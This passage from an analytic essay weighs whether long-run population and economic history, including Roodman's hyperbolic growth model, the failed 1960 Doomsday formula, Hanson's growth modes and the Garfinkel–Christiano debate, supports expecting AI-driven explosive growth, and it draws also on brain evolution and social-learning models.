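B is well above zero in every row. The last column ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, so the model can't be used to determine whether takeoff was nearly certain or extremely unlikely. Roodman suggests that if the 98% is right, the reason may be that only the lucky histories produce people who can study them. He also thinks the model is unrealistically unstable, because it has no Malthusian mechanism to hold income per person steady.

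Errors in the ancient figures make less difference than one might expect. Roodman multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates, and then divided them by the same amounts. B ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62, and the median date from 2043 to 2050. Each test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so the tests do not rule out errors that distort the shape of the curve.

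As another check, Roodman used DeLong's (1998) world output series, ending both it and his own series in 2000 to make the comparison fair. B fell from 0.595 to 0.517, and the median date for the projected growth explosion moved from 2031 to 2022, when none occurred.

The comparison also shows that the predicted date moved later as more data was added, a problem unrelated to DeLong's figures. With Roodman's own data up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031, which was 31 years away. With nineteen more years of data, the median was 2047, which was still 28 years away.

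Roodman also fitted the model to other measures. For population alone, B is 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimates, and the median date is 2175. The difference reflects both the new method and the later data, which include the fall in birth rates. The model works badly for income per person, both for the world and for France. In its typical history, income reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

### Predicting periods left out of the data

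Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but this is a weak test because Roodman had fitted the model to the same figures. For a harder test, he took 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated the years up to that date and calculated the percentile of the simulations at which actual GWP fell. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

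When the model was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used by then included the start of the Industrial Revolution. All four results since 1990 are low in the predicted range. Coefficient Giving accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

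A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence against the model than the same number of scattered misses, because it suggests that the model lacks something that persists for generations. Roodman's formal test for such runs also rejects the model. The percentiles in his preferred version pass a separate test for even spread, but he warns that this may only be because there are so few of them.

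These results support a positive B over twelve thousand years much better than they support any prediction for the next thirty.

### How population left the curve

World population growth peaked in the 1960s, within a decade of the publication of *Doomsday*. Coefficient Giving dates the peak to 1968. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), puts it in the early 1960s. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would be about 8.3 billion in mid-2026 and growing at a little over 0.8% a year.

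The table compares the 1960 formula with Roodman's population series and, for 2026, the UN projection. The formula's values are for the start of each year.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Growth rate from the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
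| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | over 100% | 0.8% |

The formula at first underestimated world population. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections were, and that population began to fall below the curve around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still above the curve in 1994. The two accounts hardly conflict, since the curve and the actual population were then within about 1% of each other.

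Actual growth fell below the formula's rate in about 1975, but population was by then so far above the curve that it stayed above it for almost two more decades. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the formula still worked, although the process behind it had changed fifteen years earlier. The curve had matched two thousand years of data, but it stopped describing growth within about a decade of the peak in the growth rate.

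Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, explains both the surge and the slowdown in population growth. Medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, so population grew quickly even though families had not decided to have more babies. As child deaths fell and contraception and city life spread, families had fewer children. Roodman's figures show births per woman falling from almost 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

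*Doomsday* had called for something similar, a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate by about half and the average family to just over two children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Origo reports that the UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

### Whether machine minds could close the loop again

The writer Scott Alexander and others have argued that the world was on course for a singularity until about 1960, when falling birth rates cancelled it. After that, extra wealth went to things like tractors, which raise output but don't produce new inventions. Wealth could also pay for more people to go to university, but this would add researchers only until everyone suited to research was doing it. AI could restore the feedback loop between wealth and invention by making it possible to turn money directly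 into researchers.

World output seems to fit this account, since its growth stopped accelerating at about the same time as population growth. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 5.0% a year in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.1% in the 1980s and 1990s. Growth then recovered to between 3.5% and 4%, partly because countries such as China were catching up with richer ones.

Lower birth rates could not have reduced the supply of inventors, or even of workers, soon enough to cause the slowdown of the 1970s. A child not born in 1970 would not have started a research career until the 1990s. Something else must have caused most of the slowdown, perhaps the end of post-war rebuilding. The theory better explains why acceleration has not resumed in the half-century since, although the number of researchers kept growing for other reasons.

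The loop would also have broken without any change in how many children people wanted. If births can sustain population growth of at most about 4% a year, the growth rate predicted by the 1960 formula passed that limit in 2002. IBTimes UK reports that critics of the formula raised this objection. The objection helps the argument about machines, because pregnancy and childhood do not limit how fast a factory can make computers. But factories also have limits, and we can't learn what they are from the history of human population.

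Roodman leaves open the possibility that the slowdown is only a pause. In his series, world output also hardly changed between 200 and 500 CE, and it was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200. After each of these pauses, growth eventually returned and became faster than before. These are weak precedents. During the earlier pauses, world population was also flat or falling, and most people lived near subsistence. Today, there is no reason to expect further income growth to lead to larger families.

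Even if machine minds do close the feedback loop, Roodman's 2047 is not a forecast of when they would make output infinite. His estimates imply that output should already have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, but it grew by only about 3.6% a year in the 2010s. If acceleration resumed from that lower rate with the same B, infinity would be about 50 years away instead of 28. There is also little reason to expect the same B, since the historical figure depends on how readily food became people and people produced ideas, while a new one would depend on how readily money became computers and computers produced ideas.

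The curve's failure after 1960 therefore supports the theory behind it more than the curve itself, because the relationship ended when one of the conditions it depended on stopped holding, as the theory predicts. But *Doomsday* did not predict which condition would fail, or when. An argument that machine minds will restart the process could also depend on a condition that nobody has noticed yet.

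### What to make of a forecast of infinity

A model that predicts something impossible can still fit the data well for decades. Some researchers called *Doomsday* absurd soon after it appeared, UA.News reports. They were right that population cannot become infinite, but the formula described population well for another thirty years. Repeated errors in the same direction and a predicted date that keeps moving later are better reasons to distrust a model, and Roodman's curve has had both since 1990.

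Roodman cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity in a formula as a sign that some important change must come before it. The population record fits their view, but the change came half a century before the singularity date of 2026, so the date gave little indication of when to expect it.

The forecast may still be right about the direction of growth. Roodman traces the predicted infinity partly to calculus, which treats invention as an endless series of tiny steps that the whole world adopts at once. That may be accurate enough when the economy grows by 1% a year, but not when it grows by 1% an hour, because people need time to build and adopt new things. Such delays would prevent infinity but still allow an enormous expansion, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such an expansion.

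Physical limits would then turn the curve into an S-shape. Roodman points out that the economy depends on a finite supply of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. His main model explodes despite its fixed natural resources because its formula lets capital and technology make up for any shortage, whereas real production always needs some energy. Economic value could grow without a matching rise in energy use, since people might come to prefer things that need very little energy, but Roodman thinks this possibility is academic.

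A simple way to add a ceiling is to borrow the term that levels off logistic growth, the share of the ceiling that remains:

growth rate of y = s × y^B × (1 − y ÷ M)

M is the highest output that physical limits allow. The growth rate peaks when output reaches B ÷ (1 + B) of M, which is about 35% if B is 0.55, and then falls towards zero.

The effect depends on how high the ceiling is. If growth starts at 3.6% a year and B is 0.55, growth peaks at only about 5% with a ceiling of ten times present output, but at almost 60% with a ceiling of 1,000 times. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold, which would allow the higher ceiling even if each dollar of output needed as much energy as it does today. On Roodman's original curve, output would reach that level only about seven months before the date of infinity, so a ceiling that high would hardly slow the explosion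 until it was nearly over.

Ceilings on output are an objection to steady growth as well as to accelerating growth. At a steady 3.6% a year, output would grow 1,000-fold in under 200 years. Anyone who rejects the hypothesis because the earth is finite should also reject the ordinary assumption that growth can continue at its present rate for centuries.

Roodman concludes that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it seem, and that instability can lead to collapse as well as explosion. To illustrate, he ran a simulation in which natural resources slowly renew themselves but economic activity uses them up. The renewal of resources brought the takeoff forward by about 1,000 years. The takeoff then used up resources faster than they could recover, and output fell to zero.

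The simulation shows only that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without ending in infinity. It keeps damage per unit of output fixed, whereas people can respond to shortages by changing what they use, for example by switching to cleaner energy. Roodman hopes this makes the scenario unrealistic. But people would need time to respond, and faster growth would give them less of it.

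## Whether early history shows one curve or a few jumps

The curves fitted to world population and output depend on estimates of how many people were alive before anyone counted them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found almost no evidence that growth sped up steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a one-off rise in the growth rate around that time explains the data at least as well.

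Growth is much faster now than it was in 1500, but there is disagreement about whether it sped up gradually or in one or two jumps. If growth rates rose gradually along with population for ten thousand years, that is good evidence that more minds cause faster growth. If they instead rose in jumps, something else may have caused them, and that cause may not recur.

### Where the ancient numbers come from

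The usual source for ancient populations is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane warns in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's figures before 1500 are mostly guesswork, as are many of the later ones. Economists who rely on the atlas also miss whatever historians have learned since 1978.

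Both sides of the argument use these numbers. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), the main attempt to model history as a few jumps, starts from DeLong's series for world output. DeLong built that series from Kremer's population figures, which came from the atlas for dates back to 10,000 BC. DeLong had no separate record of ancient output, so he worked out income per person from the rate of population growth. His early output figures therefore contain little information beyond the population figures.

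The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel, agrees that much of the historical data is made up. He adds that the people who made it up often relied on their own ideas of how populations grow. A curve may fit such figures partly because it matches those ideas.

For the period before farming, Hanson used two newer estimates. One of them, from genetic evidence, put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BC. But another commenter on Garfinkel's post warned that geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which reflects genetic diversity. If one tribe wipes out another and spreads over its land, the effective size can fall while the number of people rises. The warning probably applies to Hanson's genetic estimate too.

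The main evidence for acceleration within the farming era is that population seems to have grown faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. A modest error in the AD 1 population can reverse this apparent trend, and Christiano accepts that an error of a factor of 1.5 would be enough to undermine the evidence. The table starts from round figures close to the standard ones: 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. It changes only the middle figure.

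| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth before AD 1 | Yearly growth from AD 1 to 1500 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (1.5 times lower) | 0.033% | 0.088% | growth becomes 2.6 times as fast |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | growth becomes 1.6 times as fast |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% | growth slows by about a fifth |

A higher figure for AD 1 raises the estimated growth rate before that date and lowers it afterwards. The later rate changes much more, because the same error is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000.

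Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to the population figures as they stand, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one date at a time. The estimate of B was not clearly above 0 until about 1750, although it was clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) but also comes close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The early data therefore do not show acceleration, but they give little reason to rule it out.

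When he gave more weight to longer intervals, B was above 0 for most of the period. But this was mostly due to the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without it, B again stayed close to 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

Adding the last three centuries makes B positive, but that doesn't show whether growth followed one curve or rose in a few jumps. Garfinkel describes an economy with no growth until 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. The same method would give a B clearly above 0, even though the growth rate changed only once. Roodman objects that Kremer checked for the long runs of errors in the same direction that a wrong model tends to produce. This is a fair defence of Kremer's method, but Roodman's own curve fails such a test.

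### What archaeology and Chinese records can add

Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without the atlas. They use radioactive carbon to date charcoal, bones and other remains, then count how many dates fall in each period. They assume that more people leave more remains.

The counts need several corrections. Older remains are more likely to have disappeared, which makes early populations look too small and growth too fast. Correcting for this lowers the estimated growth rate, as *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* explains. People also leave different kinds of remains once they start farming, so Christiano doubts that the method can track changes in growth at exactly the times that matter.

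Radiocarbon dating is least useful for the centuries in dispute. In the central Mediterranean, trends become harder to interpret after about 700 BC because archaeologists date later sites less systematically, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*. Radiocarbon dates therefore can do little to correct the population figure for AD 1.

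For earlier periods, Garfinkel saw sharp surges in the published graphs, often followed by flat or falling populations. Growth during the millennia with surges was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. If growth had accelerated smoothly, it would have been faster in the later period. But he relied on graphs and summary figures and did not run his own statistical tests, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for this question. Christiano had simulated growth models with continuous acceleration and random shocks, and he thought individual runs looked much like these graphs.

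Random shocks were certainly large. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* estimates that regional populations in prehistoric Europe changed at rates mostly below 0.5% a year. Even growth of 0.2% a year is about five times the long-run average and would multiply a population by seven in a thousand years, so booms must usually have ended in stagnation or decline. The booms and busts are probably real, because *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that they also appear in the number and size of settlements.

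Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) tested acceleration more directly in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*. They used radiocarbon dates from eight regions to check whether populations grew faster as they became larger, as Western populations did between about 1650 and 1970. They found repeated waves of growth, from five in Australia to ten in Europe, in which growth sped up and then slowed. The main upward shift in population came around 8500 BC in the Middle East, 4400 BC in Europe, 3750 BC in East Asia and 350 BC in Australia.

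These results support a feedback between people and technology, but not necessarily a single curve for the whole world. A single curve would also require later waves to be faster than earlier ones. Lima and colleagues fitted a model with a maximum growth rate, so it can never reach infinity. They also averaged the data over 200 years, which can make random ups and downs look like waves, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

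Chinese population records are better than most. Christiano thinks the Chinese series is the only one in the debate that could count as evidence on its own. He expects Roodman's model to fit it better than a few separate exponentials would, though he had not tested this.

But China also shows why population is an unreliable measure of invention. Its population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, by the estimates Christiano cites. Garfinkel attributes much of this to expanded trade and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. He cites estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. In Kremer's model, the population growth would look like rapid technical progress.

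### Hanson's growth modes

Roodman treats history as one accelerating curve with random shocks. The agricultural and industrial revolutions become "gentle undulations" when plotted on logarithmic scales against the years left until 2050. But a smooth curve does not have to be hyperbolic. *Footprints to singularity* uses a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve never reaches infinity, and it fits most population figures since 1000 to within 17%.

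Hanson instead adds together several quantities that each grow at a constant rate. A fast-growing quantity can start too small to notice and eventually outgrow all the others. Total output then grows exponentially for a long time, speeds up while the new growth mode takes over, and settles at the new rate.

In a simple sum, modes do not affect one another. Hanson prefers a more flexible formula, in which x and y are the old and new modes:

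output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher value makes the switch from one mode to the next more sudden, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and at only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that the second change was slower because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

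| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Became the largest | Doubling time, preferred formula | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% for Hanson's simple sum and 1.7% for his preferred formula, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's versions has eight numbers he could adjust to fit the data, while the hyperbola has only three.

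Growth since 2000 has been slower than either version of Hanson's model predicts. The preferred formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, halfway between the slow farming rate and an eventual 11%, and the simple sum implies almost 5%. World output actually grew by about 3.6% a year in the 2010s. Roodman's model has also predicted too much growth in recent decades.

Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble earlier ones. In the preferred formula, each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 6.3 years by the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate, but it depends on just three cases. One is the change from the growth of animal brains to that of foraging societies, and he admits that brain size is not directly comparable with output.

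The simple sum gives a much wider range for the next doubling time from the same data, 0.05 to 4 years. The end date of the industrial mode is just as uncertain. If that mode lasted for as many doublings as earlier modes had, the simple sum would put its end in 1963, 2032 or 2066, or in 2162 if the comparison is with brain growth. The preferred formula gives 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed before Hanson published the estimate. The abstract of a later version of his paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

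Roodman points out that the model, taken literally, implies that every economic revolution was already under way two million years ago, at a scale too small to see. He also notes that an endless series of Hanson's modes, each much faster than the last, would itself lead to a singularity.

### Whether the smooth curve deserves the benefit of the doubt

Christiano accepts most of Garfinkel's criticism of the data but still favours continuous acceleration. A model with twice as many free parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong, so he thinks the simpler curve should be the starting assumption. He sees little reason to expect exactly two jumps, apart from the familiar stories about two revolutions. He argues that if ancient growth figures are too unreliable to use, those stories are no more reliable.

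He gives most weight to the period after 1500, which has the best data. Growth rates rose over several centuries, and three separate exponentials describe this badly. Hanson's results support him here, because the simple sum fits visibly worse without its unnamed fourth mode, which seems to exist only to make the change gradual.

Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Historians are also still guessing at the population of much of the world between 1500 and 1800, and American crops gave the Old World a one-time boost. These objections to Hanson's formula are reasonable, but they also make Garfinkel's alternative harder to test, because a transition with no specified shape can fit almost any rise in growth.

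Roodman thinks Garfinkel spent too much effort on whether B equals 1, and argues that the important question is whether B is above 0. Garfinkel agreed. His results from the early data are strong evidence against Kremer's exact formula but much weaker evidence against slower acceleration.

Roodman's model underpredicts output in 1820, so he thinks growth may be best seen as speeding up in episodes. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past.

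### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off

Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which something removed a barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow to fast growth. Most of the prominent economic historians he has read favour some version of this view. He still considers the smooth curve about as plausible.

Garfinkel summarises one version, by the historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade raised English wages and so made it worthwhile to build labour-saving machines. England also had cheap coal to run them. The resulting industries rewarded further research, and growth began to depend on invention instead of trade.

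This account explains why the revolution began in Britain. China had about 30 times as many people and comparable technology, yet made little technical progress in the same period, which would be surprising if population were the main cause of growth. Christiano replies that by 1700 both Europe and China were unusually advanced, and that China might have industrialised within a few more centuries. He estimates that Roodman's model, starting from AD 1000, could predict the date of the takeoff only to within about 500 to 1,000 years.

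With a margin that wide, the smooth curve is consistent with Britain's head start. But it would be consistent with almost any other local history too, so its fit with the Industrial Revolution is only weak evidence for the curve.

Garfinkel also argues that farming and industrial economies work too differently for one simple equation to describe both. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Farming economies also had slower transport, little education, weaker financial and legal institutions, and almost no organised research. Christiano objects that these differences explain a jump only if they all changed together, because growth would have risen gradually if each had changed at its own time. Garfinkel answers that most of them did change within a few centuries, partly because they caused one another.

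Coal cannot explain the whole rise in growth. Population was already growing quickly between 1500 and 1800, and Garfinkel agrees that coal hardly mattered until the nineteenth century. At most, coal and the machines it powered turned an existing boom into lasting growth.

Institutions are harder to separate from population. North and South Korea show how much institutions can matter. For much of their history, the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's, and population cannot explain the difference. Roodman replies that economists usually count institutions as part of technology, and that a larger population may contain more societies trying out different arrangements and copying the successful ones. Garfinkel doubts that institutions improve by accumulating ideas in this way. If he is right, more inventors would not necessarily have brought the change sooner.

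Economists have built models that produce such transitions. In one type, an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter model several phases of growth and calculate the chance of switching between them. Roodman says he has seen no simple theory that produces repeated jumps, and these models may not be simple enough to satisfy him. The models still show that growth can change suddenly without a sudden outside cause.

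### What each shape would mean for machine minds

If history followed one noisy curve, machine minds could restart the feedback that drove it, and the growth rate could keep rising for as long as that feedback lasted. If history instead moved in a few jumps, machine minds could start the next growth mode, in which the growth rate would rise once and then hold steady at the higher level. If the Industrial Revolution was a unique transition, the long historical record offers little evidence for or against another acceleration, and the case for one depends on economic theory and on what AI systems can do.

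In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers what would remain of his argument for explosive growth this century if Garfinkel were right. He would have to give up the projection from Roodman's curve. He would keep, with less confidence, the theoretical argument that automating both research and production leads to explosive growth, because it does not depend on ancient data. He also thinks even a few jumps show that growth does not always stay constant. He notes that, on Hanson's reasoning, a comparatively slow new mode would still be dramatic, since output that doubled every two years would grow a million-fold in 40 years.

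Garfinkel thinks that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%. That estimate has no deadline, and the chance of a jump within a given period depends on how we measure time. Two jumps in about 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% in any given century. Christiano would count doublings of output instead of years, since he thinks the chance of acceleration depends on how fast the economy is already growing. Hanson's foraging and farming modes each lasted about eight doublings, and a century at today's pace contains about five, which raises the chance to roughly 45%. Two past jumps are too few to establish which way of counting is right.

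A new mode might be visible before it affected the whole economy. Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up 10% of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to total growth, and a year or two later about ten. Hanson found a possible precedent in science, where the number of journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, a time when world output took about a century to double. But he warns that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down as they approach the size of the whole, so rapid growth in an AI sector would not by itself show that a new mode had begun.

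## The evolution of human minds and lists of turning points

The growth models count inventors but have no good way to represent a better one. Human evolution is the only known case in which minds themselves became far better at inventing, and Vinge used it as his main analogy for what machine minds might do. His argument has four steps, the third of which he leaves unstated:

1. Natural selection produces new designs slowly, because living animals have to test every one of them.
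2. People invent much faster because they can try out designs in their heads. Vinge puts the difference at thousands of times for many problems.
3. The difference in speed comes from the difference in minds.
4. Machine minds would be a comparable change, so the pace of invention could rise by a comparable amount.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard formulas for how mutations spread. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of 500,000, a successful one takes about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. If a second mutation helps only in combination with the first, it can't spread until the first is common, whereas engineers can change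 both parts at once. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient but have evolved only a few times, because useful halfway stages are rare.

The fourth step depends on what machine minds are like. Vinge doubts that speed alone would be enough, and asks whether a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years. His analogy therefore supports expecting large gains from machines that think better than people, but provides little evidence about machines that only think faster or exist in greater numbers.

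### What brain evolution suggests about better minds

A better mind may invent faster, but progress could still stall if each improvement in minds were much harder to make than the last. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution shows no sign of this. By his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become ten times harder, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first.

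He concedes that this comparison depends on which fossils have names and on how much improvement each stage brought. He therefore also relies on brain size, which grew roughly linearly over time or somewhat faster.

His more original argument is about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough will use more efficient light bulbs to cut the electricity bill. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the benefits of more thinking must have kept outweighing the energy it used, at least until brains stopped growing.

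One objection is that natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly over time, because hominids competed more through intelligence as they became cleverer. Brains could then have kept growing even while improvements became harder. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably did intensify, so the record may be evidence of steady rather than rising returns. But he argues that returns can't have fallen very far, because mutations with tiny benefits almost never spread.

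That reply puts a limit on how far the benefits to survival and reproduction could have fallen. These benefits can differ from the benefits to thinking. If people preferred the cleverest available mate, even a tiny mental advantage could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky raises this possibility himself and says it should lower the estimate somewhat.

Survivorship bias may also make the evolution of intelligence on Earth look easier than it was, because nobody is around to study the planets where it failed to evolve. Yudkowsky replies that if intelligence required several extremely unlikely steps, planets where it did evolve would see those steps spread fairly evenly over billions of years. One is therefore unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, though one could have occurred earlier, for example between spiders and lizards.

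From this record, Yudkowsky infers that minds able to improve themselves could accelerate sharply. Natural selection improved hominid brains from outside, at a fairly steady pace, and a cleverer hominid could not redesign its own brain. A machine mind that could redesign itself would also get better at redesigning. The inference depends on the assumption that engineers will not run into difficulties that evolution avoided. Yudkowsky thinks engineers should find every stage easier than natural selection did, but admits that the later stages could be only slightly easier and that brain size is very weak evidence of how large the returns are. The record is therefore evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below the human level, but it does not establish how quickly machine minds would improve above that level.

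### Larger brains came long before faster change

If better minds were enough to speed up invention, tools should have changed faster soon after brains grew. The table lists the main changes in stone tools, their approximate dates, and the brain sizes of the hominids alive at the time.

| Years ago | Change in tools | Brain size (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone flakes, from Lomekwi in Kenya | about 450 |
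| 2.6 million | Oldowan tools: sharp flakes struck from pebbles | 450–650 |
| 1.76 million | Acheulean tools: handaxes shaped on both sides | 600–900 |
| 300,000 | Middle Stone Age tools: flakes of planned shape, some fixed to handles | 1,200–1,450 |
| 50,000–45,000 | Lasting spread of fine blades, bone tools and ornaments | 1,350–1,500 |
| 12,000 | Farming begins | 1,350–1,500 |

Hominids made Acheulean handaxes for about one and a half million years. Later handaxes are often thinner and more symmetrical, but the basic design lasted about 60,000 generations while brains grew by well over half. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old and already indicate brains of modern size. In southern Africa, people made shell beads and engraved pieces of ochre about 75,000 years ago, but several such practices later disappeared for thousands of years.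 Complex toolkits spread widely and permanently only about 50,000 years ago, and farming began almost 40,000 years later.

The fastest changes have come since farming began, without any further growth in brain size. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, but they did not industrialise.

A defender of the argument can say that brain size is a poor measure of ability. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how the brain works rather than its size. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported in 2018 that the human brain gradually reached its present rounded shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, which is much closer in time to the spread of complex tools. But nobody knows whether the change of shape made people more inventive. And if researchers infer better thinking from better tools, they can't then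 use better thinking to explain the tools.

### Whether population and social learning set the pace

The long delays would make sense if invention depended less on how clever each person was than on how well people learned from one another. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this, partly to explain how isolated Tasmanians came to have fewer tools. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Copies usually fall short of the original, but a few are better. The average skill then changes each generation by

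change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who can learn from each other, ln is the natural logarithm, α measures how much skill a typical copy loses, and β measures how much copies vary. In a larger population there is a better chance that someone will outdo the teacher, and the next generation copies that person.

If α is seven times β, skill declines in populations below about 615 people and improves in larger ones. A population of a million gains skill about 15 times as fast as a population of 1,000, but raising the population from a million to a billion only about doubles the rate. The model is therefore better at explaining why small groups fail to build up complex tools than why large societies keep accelerating.

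Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to many small groups that exchange members. In their simulations, more frequent contact between groups had much the same effect as a denser population. Using genetic data, they estimated that Europe was about as densely populated 45,000 years ago, when complex tools became common there, as sub-Saharan Africa had been some 45,000 years earlier, when similar behaviour first appeared there. They concluded that population could explain the difference in timing without any change in mental ability.

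Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticised this explanation in 2016. They argued that the models overstate how freely learners can choose the best teacher, since children in small societies learn largely from their parents. They also pointed out that most surveys of recent hunter-gatherers find no clear link between population size and tool complexity, and that the risk of food shortages often predicts complexity better. Estimates of prehistoric population density are also very uncertain.

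Henrich and others replied that a count of one group's members is the wrong measure, because people also learn from neighbouring groups. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Nobody can count the people who were in contact with each other 90,000 years ago, and a high or low guess could make the theory fit almost any result.

More recent work suggests that social learning became important long before the first *Homo sapiens*. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared the number of steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. They reported in 2024 that tools did not become clearly more complex than an untaught individual could manage until about 600,000 years ago. Brains were also growing quickly around that time, so the finding fits a feedback loop in which better brains and teaching each made the other more valuable. Such a loop would also make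 it very hard to tell how much each contributed.

This leaves the third step of Vinge's argument only partly supported. Chimpanzee-like minds probably could not have built up technology no matter how many there were, but modern human minds were not enough on their own to do so.

If most of the human advantage came from learning to accumulate knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain that machines can't repeat. Yudkowsky replies that people may only barely be able to accumulate knowledge, since they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing, whereas machine minds could copy a complete skill exactly. In Henrich's formula, exact copying would make α zero, and even a handful of minds would keep improving as long as some learners still found better methods. But the first ability to share knowledge may have been worth much more than any later improvement in sharing it.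 Yudkowsky cites printing as evidence against this, because the industrial revolution that followed seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. This evidence is suggestive, but printing was only one of many changes in those centuries.

Early humans had large brains but almost nothing to learn from. Machine minds would start with everything people have written down, so they would at least not have to repeat the long delay.

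### Lists of turning points

Several writers have tried to measure acceleration across all of this history, and much earlier history too, by listing major turning points and comparing the gaps between them. In François Meyer's 1947 list of four dates, each gap is about 40% as long as the one before. If this pattern continued, the next turning point would have come in about 2014, and infinitely many more would follow before about 2195.

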